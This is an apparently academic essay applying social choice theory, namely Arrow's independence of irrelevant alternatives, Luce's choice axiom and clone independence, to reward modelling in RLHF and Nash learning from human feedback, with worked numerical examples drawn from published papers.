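The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced IIA in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, second edition 1963). It requires a group's choice from a menu to depend only on how people rank the alternatives on that menu. If people change their minds only about alternatives that are not on the menu, the choice has to stay the same.

Arrow then illustrated the condition with an example that fits a different one. Three voters rank four candidates and give them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Voters 1 and 2 rank them x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, ahead of z with 8. If y drops out and the others get 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7, although all three voters had ranked y below x. This is a fair criticism of the Borda count, but Arrow's condition compares two preference profiles on the same menu, while his example removes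 a candidate and leaves the voters' preferences unchanged. Charles Plott and Bengt Hansson both noticed the mismatch. Paramesh Ray distinguished the various conditions in *Independence from Irrelevant Alternatives* (1973), and *Global independence of irrelevant alternatives and Condorcet choice function*, an article on another variant, still refers readers to him.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) state two of the conditions side by side in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. In their model, a rule takes a menu S and a profile R and returns a social ranking of S.

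- Arrow's IIA: if two profiles agree about everything in S, the rule ranks S the same way for both.
- Menu independence: if alternatives leave the menu and the profile stays the same, the rule ranks the remaining alternatives as before.

They argue that Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it among his conditions, because the group in his framework chooses from every menu using one fixed ranking of all alternatives. To their knowledge, only Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, had pointed this out.

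Arrow's IIA and menu independence together imply a pairwise condition, which says that the social ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Suppose everyone ranks x and y the same way in two profiles. Arrow's IIA gives both profiles the same result on the menu {x, y}, and menu independence extends that result to every larger menu. The pairwise condition does not follow from Arrow's IIA without menu independence. Many writers call the pairwise condition IIA as well, as Maskin (2024) does in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*.

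Luce's condition comes from psychology. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), R. Duncan Luce described a single chooser whose choices are partly random. He required the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. If a customer orders tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. Because there is only one chooser, no one's preferences have to be combined with anyone else's. When Pattanaik and Barrett studied random choices by groups in the mid-1980s, they imposed Luce's condition and a probabilistic version of Arrow's as separate assumptions.

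| Condition | Held fixed | Varied | What must not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's IIA | The menu, and preferences within it | Preferences about everything else | The social ranking of the menu |
| Menu independence | All preferences | The menu | The social ranking of the alternatives that remain |
| Pairwise IIA | Each person's preference between x and y | All other preferences, and the menu | The social ranking of x and y |
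| Luce's condition | One chooser's tastes | The menu | The ratio of two options' probabilities |

### Which premises of Arrow's theorem survive

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a complete social ranking without cycles. With three or more alternatives, no such rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

1. It gives a ranking for every possible profile.
2. If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
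3. No single person's preferences always decide the result.
4. It satisfies pairwise IIA.

Maskin notes that nearly every voting rule in use meets the first three conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options meets the last three, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies however many possible texts there are, since any three are enough to create the problem. Better data does not remove it. Suppose every annotator could rank every possible text, and the reward followed the Borda score under some fixed distribution D that gives each text a positive probability. The scores are numbers, so the ranking is complete and has no cycles. If every annotator prefers x to y, each ranks x above y and above every text they rank below y, so x scores higher. No annotator is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, the rule must therefore violate pairwise IIA, whatever D is. Developers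 can change where the reversals occur by choosing a different D, but this cannot eliminate them.

Two other premises are less secure. The first is that the rule must produce a ranking. A reward model ranks outputs, but developers deploy a policy, and Nash learning from human feedback produces a policy without ranking anything. For rules that pick winners, dropping the ranking does little to avoid Arrow's result, because Sen extended the theorem to group choices that need not satisfy any internal consistency condition. However, Nash learning also randomizes, and neither theorem covers randomized choice.

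The second is that the rule must handle every possible profile. Real preferences about text have some structure. Dai and Fleisig describe each text by d numerical features and each annotator by d weights, and an annotator's score for a text is the weighted sum of its features. Structure sometimes prevents majority cycles, as in the vote on a tax rate, but in the feature model three annotators and two features are enough to produce one. Peitler and Schlag mention another restriction that does not help, the assumption that every individual evaluates lotteries by expected utility.

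### Changing the generator and keeping the annotators

Applying Arrow's IIA to generated text requires deciding which texts are available. If every possible text is available, two preference profiles that agree on the available texts are identical, so the condition rules nothing out. The pairwise condition still rules out some methods, including the Borda score.

If the sampled responses are the only options, the idealized reward satisfies Arrow's IIA, because its scores depend only on comparisons among those responses. It violates menu independence, because a different sample can change the order of the same two responses. A hypothetical Borda count over the whole universe with fixed weights would satisfy menu independence but violate Arrow's IIA. Its ranking of x and y would not change with the sample, but it would depend on people's opinions of texts they will never see.

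Developers can test menu independence directly by having the same people compare samples from each of two generators, such as a model before and after reinforcement learning. They then fit one reward to each set of comparisons and check whether the two rewards rank the shared responses in the same order. They can also avoid collecting new labels by reweighting existing comparisons to imitate a different generator. Changing the generator usually makes a response rarer without eliminating it, so the condition extends naturally to any two sampling distributions that can both produce the responses in question. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this extended condition, but the three-response example violates it once c's share crosses 20 percent.

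The test assumes that people's preferences don't change when the menu does. Sen gave reasons to doubt this. In one of his examples, which Bossert and Suzumura quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if the basket had held two. Her choices violate the standard consistency conditions, yet they make sense to anyone who knows the rule of manners behind them. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms.

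In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. The person would accept, but stays home after learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. The extra option reveals something about the others, which Sen called the "epistemic value" of the menu. Luce and Howard Raiffa had made a similar point in 1957 about restaurants, where a customer can infer from the dishes on the menu what sort of place it is.

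An annotator who ranks nine responses side by side is in much the same position. Suppose one of the responses is a refusal to answer a medical question. It looks prudent next to eight reckless answers, but lazy if one of the eight is careful and useful. The annotator's values are the same in both cases, and the good answer only shows what the model could have done.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the usual reply, that redefining the alternatives can normally remove this dependence on the menu. "The last apple" and "an apple when another is left" then count as different alternatives. Bossert and Suzumura keep the original alternatives and list which ones a norm forbids on each menu. A chooser is then consistent if some preference relation ranks each choice at least as high as every option the norm allows on that menu. For the tea party, they distinguish the items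 on offer, such as tea, from their consequences, such as having tea in a house with cocaine.

These repairs work well for a theorist who knows which norm or consequence matters. But a reward model doesn't receive the other responses in the batch as input, so it gives the refusal the same score whatever appeared beside it. Redefinition also goes too far if a response counts as a new alternative in every batch, because then no alternative ever appears on two menus and menu independence holds trivially. Showing annotators two responses at a time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a pair is still a menu.

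### Luce's condition and the finished policy

Once the reward is fixed, the ideal policy satisfies Luce's condition exactly. Dividing the formula for one response's probability by the formula for another's gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(x)}{\pi^{*}(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; e^{\,(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}.$$

The formula for this ratio includes no third response, so the ratio would stay the same if developers barred the policy from producing some other response and optimized again with the same reward. But the difference r(x) − r(y) may depend on which other responses people compared. In the three-response example with equal sampling, b is about 1.36 times as likely as a whether or not the policy can produce c, though b leads only because of its comparisons with c. The policy therefore satisfies Luce's condition even though its reward violates menu independence.

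Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, works out which policies have this property. An agent chooses among actions with scores q, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities may depend only on the difference between their scores. Call this function ψ. Since the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c is the ratio of a to c, it follows that

$$\psi(s)\,\psi(t) = \psi(s+t).$$

If better actions must also be more probable, the only solutions are exponentials, so each action's probability is proportional to e^{q/β} for some positive β. (Pitis writes β for what is 1/β here.) The argument needs at least three actions, because with two, any increasing function works. The pairwise comparisons in RLHF alone therefore cannot justify the exponential form. When there is a reference policy, the same reasoning applies with the extra factor π_ref, and Pitis calls the result "generalized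 IIA".

A second axiom, Value IIA, concerns what the whole menu is worth to the agent. It makes the probability of an action depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Together with a requirement that improving an option never lowers the menu's value, it forces the value to be

$$V(S) = \beta \log \sum_{a \in S} e^{\,q_a/\beta}.$$

This equals the policy's average score plus β times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Removing an action of probability p lowers this total by −β log(1 − p). With four equally good actions and β = 1, removing one lowers it by log(4/3), or about 0.29. Pitis admits that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the argument depends on it.

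Under these axioms, adding an option never makes a menu worse, because every action's score stays fixed when the menu changes. This rules out cases like the tea invitation, where adding cocaine made the menu worse for the person invited. Fixed scores are reasonable for a robot whose actions have known consequences, and Pitis points out that they let engineers add or remove actions without recalibrating the rest. Scores that come from comparisons with other generated responses do not stay fixed when the set of responses changes. Pitis also warns that IIA is a poor assumption when several options are near-duplicates.

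The condition can also fail when a language model samples its answers. Pitis applies it one step at a time and leaves open what would guarantee it for whole sequences. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "No" and have one possible ending, while the other half begin with "Yes" and split evenly between two endings. The "No" answer is twice as common as either "Yes" answer. Lowering the temperature to one half squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which changes nothing here because the options at each step are equally likely. But if the model could not produce the second "Yes" ending, and the other two answers kept their ratio of two to one, the squaring would make that ratio four to one. At the lower temperature, the ratio between two whole answers therefore depends on whether a third is possible.

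### Spoilers, sick children and intensity

The main argument for IIA is that it stops people from changing a result by adding candidates. Maskin illustrates this with a stylized version of the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25 percent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 percent moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60 percent. Every voter has the same preference between Kasich and Trump in both cases, so under pairwise IIA Kasich has to beat Trump in both.

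Protection against spoilers matters more when the options are generated, because producing another response with a language model takes almost no effort, while a political spoiler has to find supporters and get onto the ballot. This is particularly true if the person running the model cares about the result.

The case against IIA is that it discards information about how much is at stake. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the fifth is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys each. Four of the five prefer x, and under pairwise IIA the choice can depend only on the children's preferences between x and y. Peitler and Schlag then imagine four more alternatives, in each of which one of the healthy children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. These are not on offer,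 but the children's preferences about them show that a toy is trivial compared with a life.

*Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare* (Osborne, 1976) separates the parts of Arrow's condition that matter here. "Localism" excludes alternatives outside the menu, and "ordinalism" excludes everything about people's tastes except the order in which they rank things. The children's example is a reason to question both.

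Maskin uses only rankings but infers some information about intensity of preference from them. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank three alternatives x, z, y and 55 percent rank them y, x, z. The Borda count, which gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, puts x first, with 245 points per hundred voters against 210 for y. If the 45 percent switch to x, y, z, then y wins by 255 to 245. No voter has changed their ranking of x relative to y, so the new result violates pairwise IIA. Maskin defends the change because the difference in utility between x and y is probably larger when a voter ranks z between them. Whatever three levels of utility a person has, x and y occupy the highest and lowest if z is between them, and two adjacent levels if it is not. The inference requires that an observer has no advance reason to treat the three alternatives differently.

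Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The social ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles if each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. Plurality rule and instant runoff still fail this condition. Only the Borda count satisfies it together with several mild axioms. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) instead assumes finitely many voters and adds an extra axiom. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies rules other than the Borda count.

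For generated options it is possible to work out what this measure of intensity amounts to. Take one person who prefers x to y, and calculate the Borda scores from that person's ranking alone. Samples that they rank above both or below both add the same amount to each score and cancel out. What remains is

$$B(x) - B(y) = D(\text{between } x \text{ and } y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D(x)+D(y)\big),$$

where the first term is the share of the generator's output that the person ranks between the two. The score for the population averages these differences, with a minus sign for everyone who prefers y. People therefore have more influence over x and y when the generator happens to write more responses that they would put between them. In Maskin's first profile, x stays ahead of y only while z makes up more than a tenth of the samples.

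Maskin's inference is plausible if the responses ranked between x and y are an unbiased mix, but a policy already shaped by earlier training rounds doesn't produce one. A generator could also deliberately help x by writing responses that x's supporters rank below x but above y. Maskin's weaker condition doesn't prevent this, since it allows the number of alternatives between x and y to matter.

### Two ways to let context back in

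Peitler and Schlag ask how little one must give up to avoid Arrow's result. They still require that the group's evaluation follow expected utility, respect unanimous preferences, and treat people alike. No rule can meet these requirements along with both Arrow's IIA and menu independence, so they weaken each of those two conditions in turn, using a notion of comparable alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set if every person finds some lottery over the set exactly as good, which means that nobody thinks it better than the best option in the set or worse than the worst.

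Their first theorem keeps Arrow's IIA but weakens menu independence, requiring only that removing comparable alternatives from the menu not affect the rest. Only one rule then remains, which they call menu-contingent utilitarianism. It scales each person's utilities so that the worst alternative on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up. The second theorem keeps menu independence but lets the rule depend on preferences outside the menu, unless they concern comparable alternatives. Again one rule remains, setting-contingent utilitarianism, which sets the scale by the worst and best of all possible alternatives. Both theorems need at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, a requirement that text easily meets.

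The two rules disagree about the sick child. If only x and y are on the menu, menu-contingent utilitarianism gives x four points and y one, so the child dies. If the scale also includes the four imagined alternatives, a missing toy costs each healthy child perhaps a thousandth of a point, so x still has four points but y wins with almost five.

When the options are generated responses, the menu-contingent rule gives extreme ones great influence. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about x and y, and the rule declares a tie. The generator then adds a response z that the first group finds appalling. On the new scale, the first group gives x 1 point, y 0.9 and z 0, while the second gives y 1, z 0.5 and x 0. Now y wins by 1.9 to 1, because adding z shrinks the first group's gap between x and y to 0.1 points. A single appearance of z is enough to change the result, whereas under the Borda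 score z's influence depends on how often it appears.

The setting-contingent rule avoids this by fixing the scale once, but for text that would require knowing which of all possible responses each person likes most and least. Peitler and Schlag recommend this rule for public policy, where successive decisions should be consistent. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, and for cases where preferences outside the menu are unknown or utilities have no natural limits. Utilities over open-ended text have no natural limits, so by their advice it calls for the menu-contingent rule, which a generator can influence. They also caution that a planner who is allowed to tailor the context to each case can justify almost any decision.

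### Evidence and weight

Judgments about a third response can affect the ranking of x and y in two ways. They can be evidence of what people think of x and y, since annotators who favored careful sourcing in a hundred other answers will probably favor the better sourced of these two. Or they can change how much people's preferences between x and y count, as z's position does in Maskin's example, where everyone's view of x and y is already known. This distinction appears to be unpublished, but without it IIA seems to prohibit machine learning altogether. A reward model has to use other responses as evidence, because nobody will ever compare most pairs. Pairwise IIA restricts what a rule does with people's actual preferences, not how anyone finds out what those preferences are.

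Unlimited comparisons of every pair would separate evidence from weight. Evidence from other responses would then be redundant, so any influence they still had would be weight. The Borda theorem assumes this much data, and the order still depends on D.

Bradley–Terry training mixes the two because it gives each response a single score. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer x to z, 60 percent prefer y to z, and nobody has compared x with y. The fitted scores put x 1.39 above z and y 0.41 above it, which implies that 73 percent prefer x to y. This is a sensible guess, and it is correct if annotators are noisy observers of a single quality. If annotators want different things, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Suppose direct comparisons then show that it is 30 percent. If z was only evidence, the new figure should replace the guess, but a Bradley–Terry fit produces scores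 that compromise between all three results.

The alternative is to learn a function that takes both texts and predicts how many people prefer one to the other. This function can draw on every comparison in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning as optimizing the policy directly against such preferences. The other responses then serve mainly as evidence, although they regain some influence when majority preferences form a cycle.

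Evidence of this kind depends on patterns in people's preferences that Arrow's theorem doesn't assume. If every ranking of all texts were equally likely, a person's opinion of z would reveal little about how they rank x and y beyond what consistency requires. For example, someone who ranks x above z and z above y must rank x above y. Learning works because people who like one well-sourced answer tend to like other well-sourced answers.

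Intensity of preference complicates this distinction. Maskin uses z as evidence of how strongly people feel, and his rule gives stronger feelings more weight. This assumes that intensity should count, which is a moral question, and that the responses ranked between two others measure it, which depends on the generator. Developers could instead ask annotators directly how much better one answer is. Maskin objects to asking voters this because nobody can check their answers and they have an incentive to exaggerate. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behavior a less pressing concern in RLHF, partly because RLHF doesn't pick a single winner. A contractor paid to rate thousands of answers also has much less reason to exaggerate than a voter with a favorite candidate.

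## Near-duplicate outputs and how much they should count

When adding a third generated response reverses the ranking of two others, the third may well be a reworded copy of one of them. Elections seldom have this problem. A party can field two similar candidates, but each must be a real person willing to stand, and voters would notice many versions of the same candidate. A language model produces such versions by default because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, its probability concentrates on a few kinds of answer, each with many wordings that differ in length, order or phrasing. The number of wordings annotators see for each answer depends at least as much on sampling and filtering as on anyone's preferences.

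### Clones in an election

The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined the problem in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a particular candidate outside the group wins, or whether one of the clones wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) restates these definitions, then adapts them to reward models.

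The definition looks only at rankings, so clones need not be equally good. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of people rank the responses a, b, c and 40 percent rank them b, c, a, response c is a clone of b even though everyone thinks it worse. Adding c as a third, equally common response changes the Borda winner from a to b, which then leads by 0.633 to 0.567. (Alternatives x and z in Maskin's first profile are clones too. Independence of clones therefore rules out the very effect that Maskin defends as a measure of intensity.)

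Now suppose that people are indifferent between b and c and choose at random when comparing them. Then b's score drops to (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.467, and a wins because its score is still 0.567. In a contest between two kinds of answer, copies change the Borda result only if people tend to agree about which copy is better.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's condition can predict badly when an option is duplicated, even when there is only one chooser. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, with an example about a Debussy recording and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. In the version most people now tell, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for the paint. Luce's condition keeps the ratio of car trips to red-bus trips at one to one. If the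 commuter doesn't care about color, the two buses are equally likely, so each of the three options gets a third, and the predicted share of car trips falls from a half to a third. A sensible forecast would keep the car at one half and give each bus a quarter.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to raise this objection against RLHF. In its example, "dog", "cat" and "feline" are three guesses at a person's favorite pet. Adding "feline" should take choices away from "cat" and none from "dog". Almost any text has equivalents like this, so people's choices among texts violate Luce's condition. The formula that converts rewards into predicted choices, however, satisfies it exactly.

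A simple model has two kinds of people and two categories of message. Each person likes all the messages in one category equally and gets nothing from the other. Suppose 60 percent prefer the first category, and annotators pick the best of three messages, two from the first category and one from the second. The 60 percent split evenly between their two messages, so the messages get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices. The best-fitting reward is then higher for the second category, by ln(4/3) or about 0.29, and training pushes the policy toward what the minority wants. With one message from each category, the choices split 60 to 40 and the first category gets the higher reward.

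More generally, let ζ be the probability that the generator writes a first-category message, and let k be the number of messages on each menu. Among menus that contain both categories, the average share of first-category messages is

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{k}}{1 - \zeta^{k} - (1-\zeta)^{k}}.$$

A reward model that scored both categories equally would predict that annotators choose the first category with frequency F(ζ). If they choose it less often, fitting the model gives it a lower reward than the second. With pairs, F is one half whatever the generator does, so the category the majority prefers gets the higher reward. With menus of three or more, that category gets the lower reward whenever the majority is smaller than F(ζ), which can happen because the generator already writes mostly what most people want. For example, if menus have four messages and the generator writes first-category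 messages 80 percent of the time, F is about 0.66, so the first category gets the lower reward even if 60 percent of people prefer it.

Xu and colleagues used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and answers from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short sentence, and GPT-4 added some detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 percent of cases, whether it was choosing from two answers or four. A reward model trained on 800 pairs chose the preferred answer in around 70 percent of tests. A reward model trained instead on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than chance and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The three GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the choices, so each got about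 23 percent, less than the 30 percent that went to the single GPT-3.5 answer.

One prompt with simulated annotators is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but the arithmetic is the same whichever models wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues consider the flaw mild for the usual method, which fits a reward to pairwise comparisons. They suggest, with some reservations, converting larger menus into pairs. This works for full rankings, such as those behind InstructGPT, because 60 percent of people place each first-category message above the second-category one. It doesn't work for best-of-three choices, where the lone second-category message beats each rival 40 percent of the time and loses to it 30 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had annotators pick the best of four samples, a format in which the problem can arise.

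Some less common methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, uses the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards. It correctly learns from a 60–40 split that a first-category message should be 1.5 times as likely as a second-category one. But if the first category contains 10 messages and the second 100, the first category's total probability is only 15/(15 + 100), or 13 percent. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, since there are far more ways to word an idea that takes a thousand words than one that takes ten.

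### Weighting responses by the space around them

Pairwise comparisons stop protecting against exact copies once there are three kinds of answer. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with a population in which 40 percent rank three responses a, b, c; 30 percent rank them c, a, b; and 30 percent rank them b, c, a. Choices are slightly random, so people pick their favorite over their second choice about 91 percent of the time. The table gives the share of people who prefer each response to each rival, and the Borda totals before and after adding an exact copy of c.

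| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy raises c's share of the menu from a third to a half, and b overtakes a when that share passes about 42 percent. Copying c helps b, which does well against c, but doesn't help c. Somebody who wanted b to win could therefore add many versions of c to the menu.

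Developers can merge exact copies before training. Rewordings are harder, because there is no clear point at which two answers stop being the same. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define a condition in terms of distance. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and measure how far apart two embeddings are. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every menu and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response x′ within ε of an existing response x gives

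$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ on the old menu},$$

where r is the reward before the addition and r′ the reward after it. Tideman's condition protects only the winner, while this one protects every score. Standard reward learning fails it because the copy of c lies at distance zero and still changes the order of a and b, so no smaller ε could help.

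Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other listed response. For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of about 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall slightly.

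Training then multiplies the term for each comparison by the weights of both responses. By the same argument as for the Borda theorem, the resulting reward ranks responses by

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,P(x \succ y),$$

so the weights replace the sampling distribution D. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinion changes only gradually with distance and there are enough comparisons of every pair. If the responses are evenly spread over the space, the method gives the same reward as ordinary training.

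They tried it on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. After ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest on a dataset with extra near-copies. With the weighted method, each topic's average reward was about the same on both datasets. Each description appeared in only one comparison, so the method worked with much less data than the theorem assumes. The researchers built the example to show that the problem can occur, and caution that real answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct categories.

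Someone still has to choose the embedding, the distance and the space of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues say that designers then have to specify which responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. These choices can make very different answers look like near-duplicates. Two answers that recommend 10 and 100 milligrams of a drug, for example, are probably close together in most embeddings, even though a patient should not treat them as interchangeable. The choices can also give a bizarre answer a large weight because no other answers are near it. A manipulator who can no longer gain by submitting fifty copies of a response could therefore submit a few outlandish ones instead.

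### Lotteries that ignore copies

Nash learning from human feedback does without such weights. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that its objective leads to a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn later developed. A lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives. Let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

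$$\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x)\,q(y)\,m(x,y) \ge 0.$$

If indifferent people choose by tossing a coin, the margin m(x, y) equals 2P(x ≻ y) − 1. The policy with the best worst-case win rate, the target of Nash learning, therefore also has the best worst-case margin, so it is a maximal lottery. A lottery is maximal if no response has a Borda score above one half against samples drawn from the lottery itself.

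The population in the last table has a majority cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Its maximal lottery gives about 42.5 percent each to a and c and 15 percent to b. If someone adds an exact copy of c, the two copies share c's 42.5 percent, and a and b keep their probabilities. The sensible forecast for the buses follows the same pattern. The lottery first treats a family of clones as one alternative, then divides the family's probability as it would if the clones were the only alternatives. This property is called composition consistency, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig.

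Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2, a small Google model, with a prompt that asks for its favorite color. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population in which 40% of people rank the colors red, green, blue and 60% rank them blue, red, green. When the only options were red and blue, both RLHF and a form of Nash learning trained the model to answer blue. When green was added, the RLHF model switched to red almost every time, while the Nash learning model still answered blue. They present this as a test of irrelevant alternatives, but it is also a test of clones, because everyone ranks green directly below red. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the Nash learning model gave each color about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on one arbitrarily.

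Open-ended text allows many more answers than a choice among three color words, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues do not expect any one text to beat every other. A good answer would at best tie with its own paraphrases. They instead use the Smith set, the smallest group of alternatives in which every member beats everything outside the group. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, this set might contain many good summaries.

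Near-copies remain a difficulty because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery however close it is to the original. If 50.1 percent of people prefer a new version of c to the old one, and the two do equally well against everything else, the new version takes the old one's entire 42.5 percent probability. Individual probabilities can therefore jump, though this is harmless when the versions are interchangeable in use.

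A larger difficulty is that the experiments used no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, whereas in deployment Nash learning has one. Halpern and colleagues equate it with maximal lotteries only when there is no such penalty. With a penalty of weight τ, the equilibrium of the game they describe satisfies

$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,P(y \succ \pi^{*})/\tau},$$

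where P(y ≻ π\*) is the probability that a random person prefers y to a sample from the policy. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer a to answer b, and τ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy always gives a. With it, the odds of a over b are e, or about 2.7, times the odds in the reference policy. If the reference policy produces a and b equally often, the trained policy gives a 73 percent of the time. If b instead has nine wordings, each as likely under the reference policy as a, that falls to 23 percent. (Dividing a fixed probability among more wordings of b would change nothing.) Regularization can thus bring back the influence of copies that the lottery had removed.

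### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues doubt that removing the influence of near-duplicates is always desirable. They imagine a language model that summarizes a group's views neutrally 99 times in 100 but otherwise insults a minority, so a sample might contain 99 neutral statements and one insulting one. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a clone-proof rule in effect holds a majority vote between two options, and the insulting statement wins if 51 percent prefer it. They are criticizing the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that picks group statements with the Schulze rule, which is clone-proof. They add that independence of clones is brittle, and mention a published election in which near-copies affect the Schulze winner.

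The fact that 99 percent of the output was neutral is surely informative, but giving up clone-proofness is not enough to make use of it. The insult also wins under the Borda count, scoring 0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.510 against about 0.500 for each neutral statement. Being numerous helps the neutral statements only if people broadly agree on which of them is best. If everyone ranks them in the same order, the 51 percent who prefer the insult place the best neutral statement second of a hundred and the others place it first, so its Borda score is about 0.99.

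Protecting the minority requires a rule that uses frequency differently. Chooi and colleagues favor the proportional veto core, under which a group can block a statement if it prefers a large enough share of the generator's output to that statement. Here the 49 percent prefer 99 percent of the output to the insult, so they can block it.

The penalty in ordinary RLHF also preserves frequency, though as a side effect. A 51–49 split gives the insult a reward lead of 0.04. With β = 0.1, this raises its probability from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. The insult stays rare because of the reference policy, which also makes the number of wordings matter.

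Whether 99 copies should count for more than one depends on why there are 99. The number is noise if there are many copies because an idea is long and has many paraphrases, an engineer lowered the model's sampling temperature, or someone resubmitted the same answer. But if 99 residents independently submitted the same complaint to a consultation, the number is evidence of how widely people share it. This evidence matters most while votes are missing, because once everyone has voted on the complaint, the votes measure its support better than the number of authors does.

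The output frequencies of a language model lie somewhere between these cases. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model before any training on feedback to a random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one person at random and adopts that person's favorite. The voters are the people whose writing is in the training data, and someone who wrote ten times as much has ten times the chance of being picked. Output frequency then partly reflects what people think, but it gives more weight to those who write a lot. In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues draw the characteristics of a random voter and ask the model to answer from that person's perspective. The number of copies of an answer then reflects how many people would give it, as far as the model can imitate them.

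Chooi and colleagues also use frequency to measure how much influence each group deserves, and it could serve that purpose even if everyone's preferences were known. They acknowledge that this works only if the generator is acceptable to the people it serves. If a generator wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, the 49 percent could not block any of the insults.

Developers can test whether the number of wordings affects a result by adding paraphrases of one answer and repeating the calculation. If it does, they can merge the wordings and then decide how much weight to give the merged answer. They can weight it the same as any other answer, by its share of the samples, or by the number of people who would have proposed it. Ordinary reward learning uses the share of the samples by default, which is hard to justify when that share depends mostly on sampling settings. For statements meant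 to represent a group, the number of people is the better basis, provided someone has asked them.

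## Scoring outputs that nobody has compared

Asking more people about more responses shows only how they rank those responses, and a deployed model will mostly write others. A voting rule cannot score these new responses. The Borda count, for example, can rank the candidates in a mayoral election from the ballots, but it gives no score to a citizen who did not run. A reward model can score any text because it learns to compute scores from a text's features, so it does not need a fixed list of alternatives.

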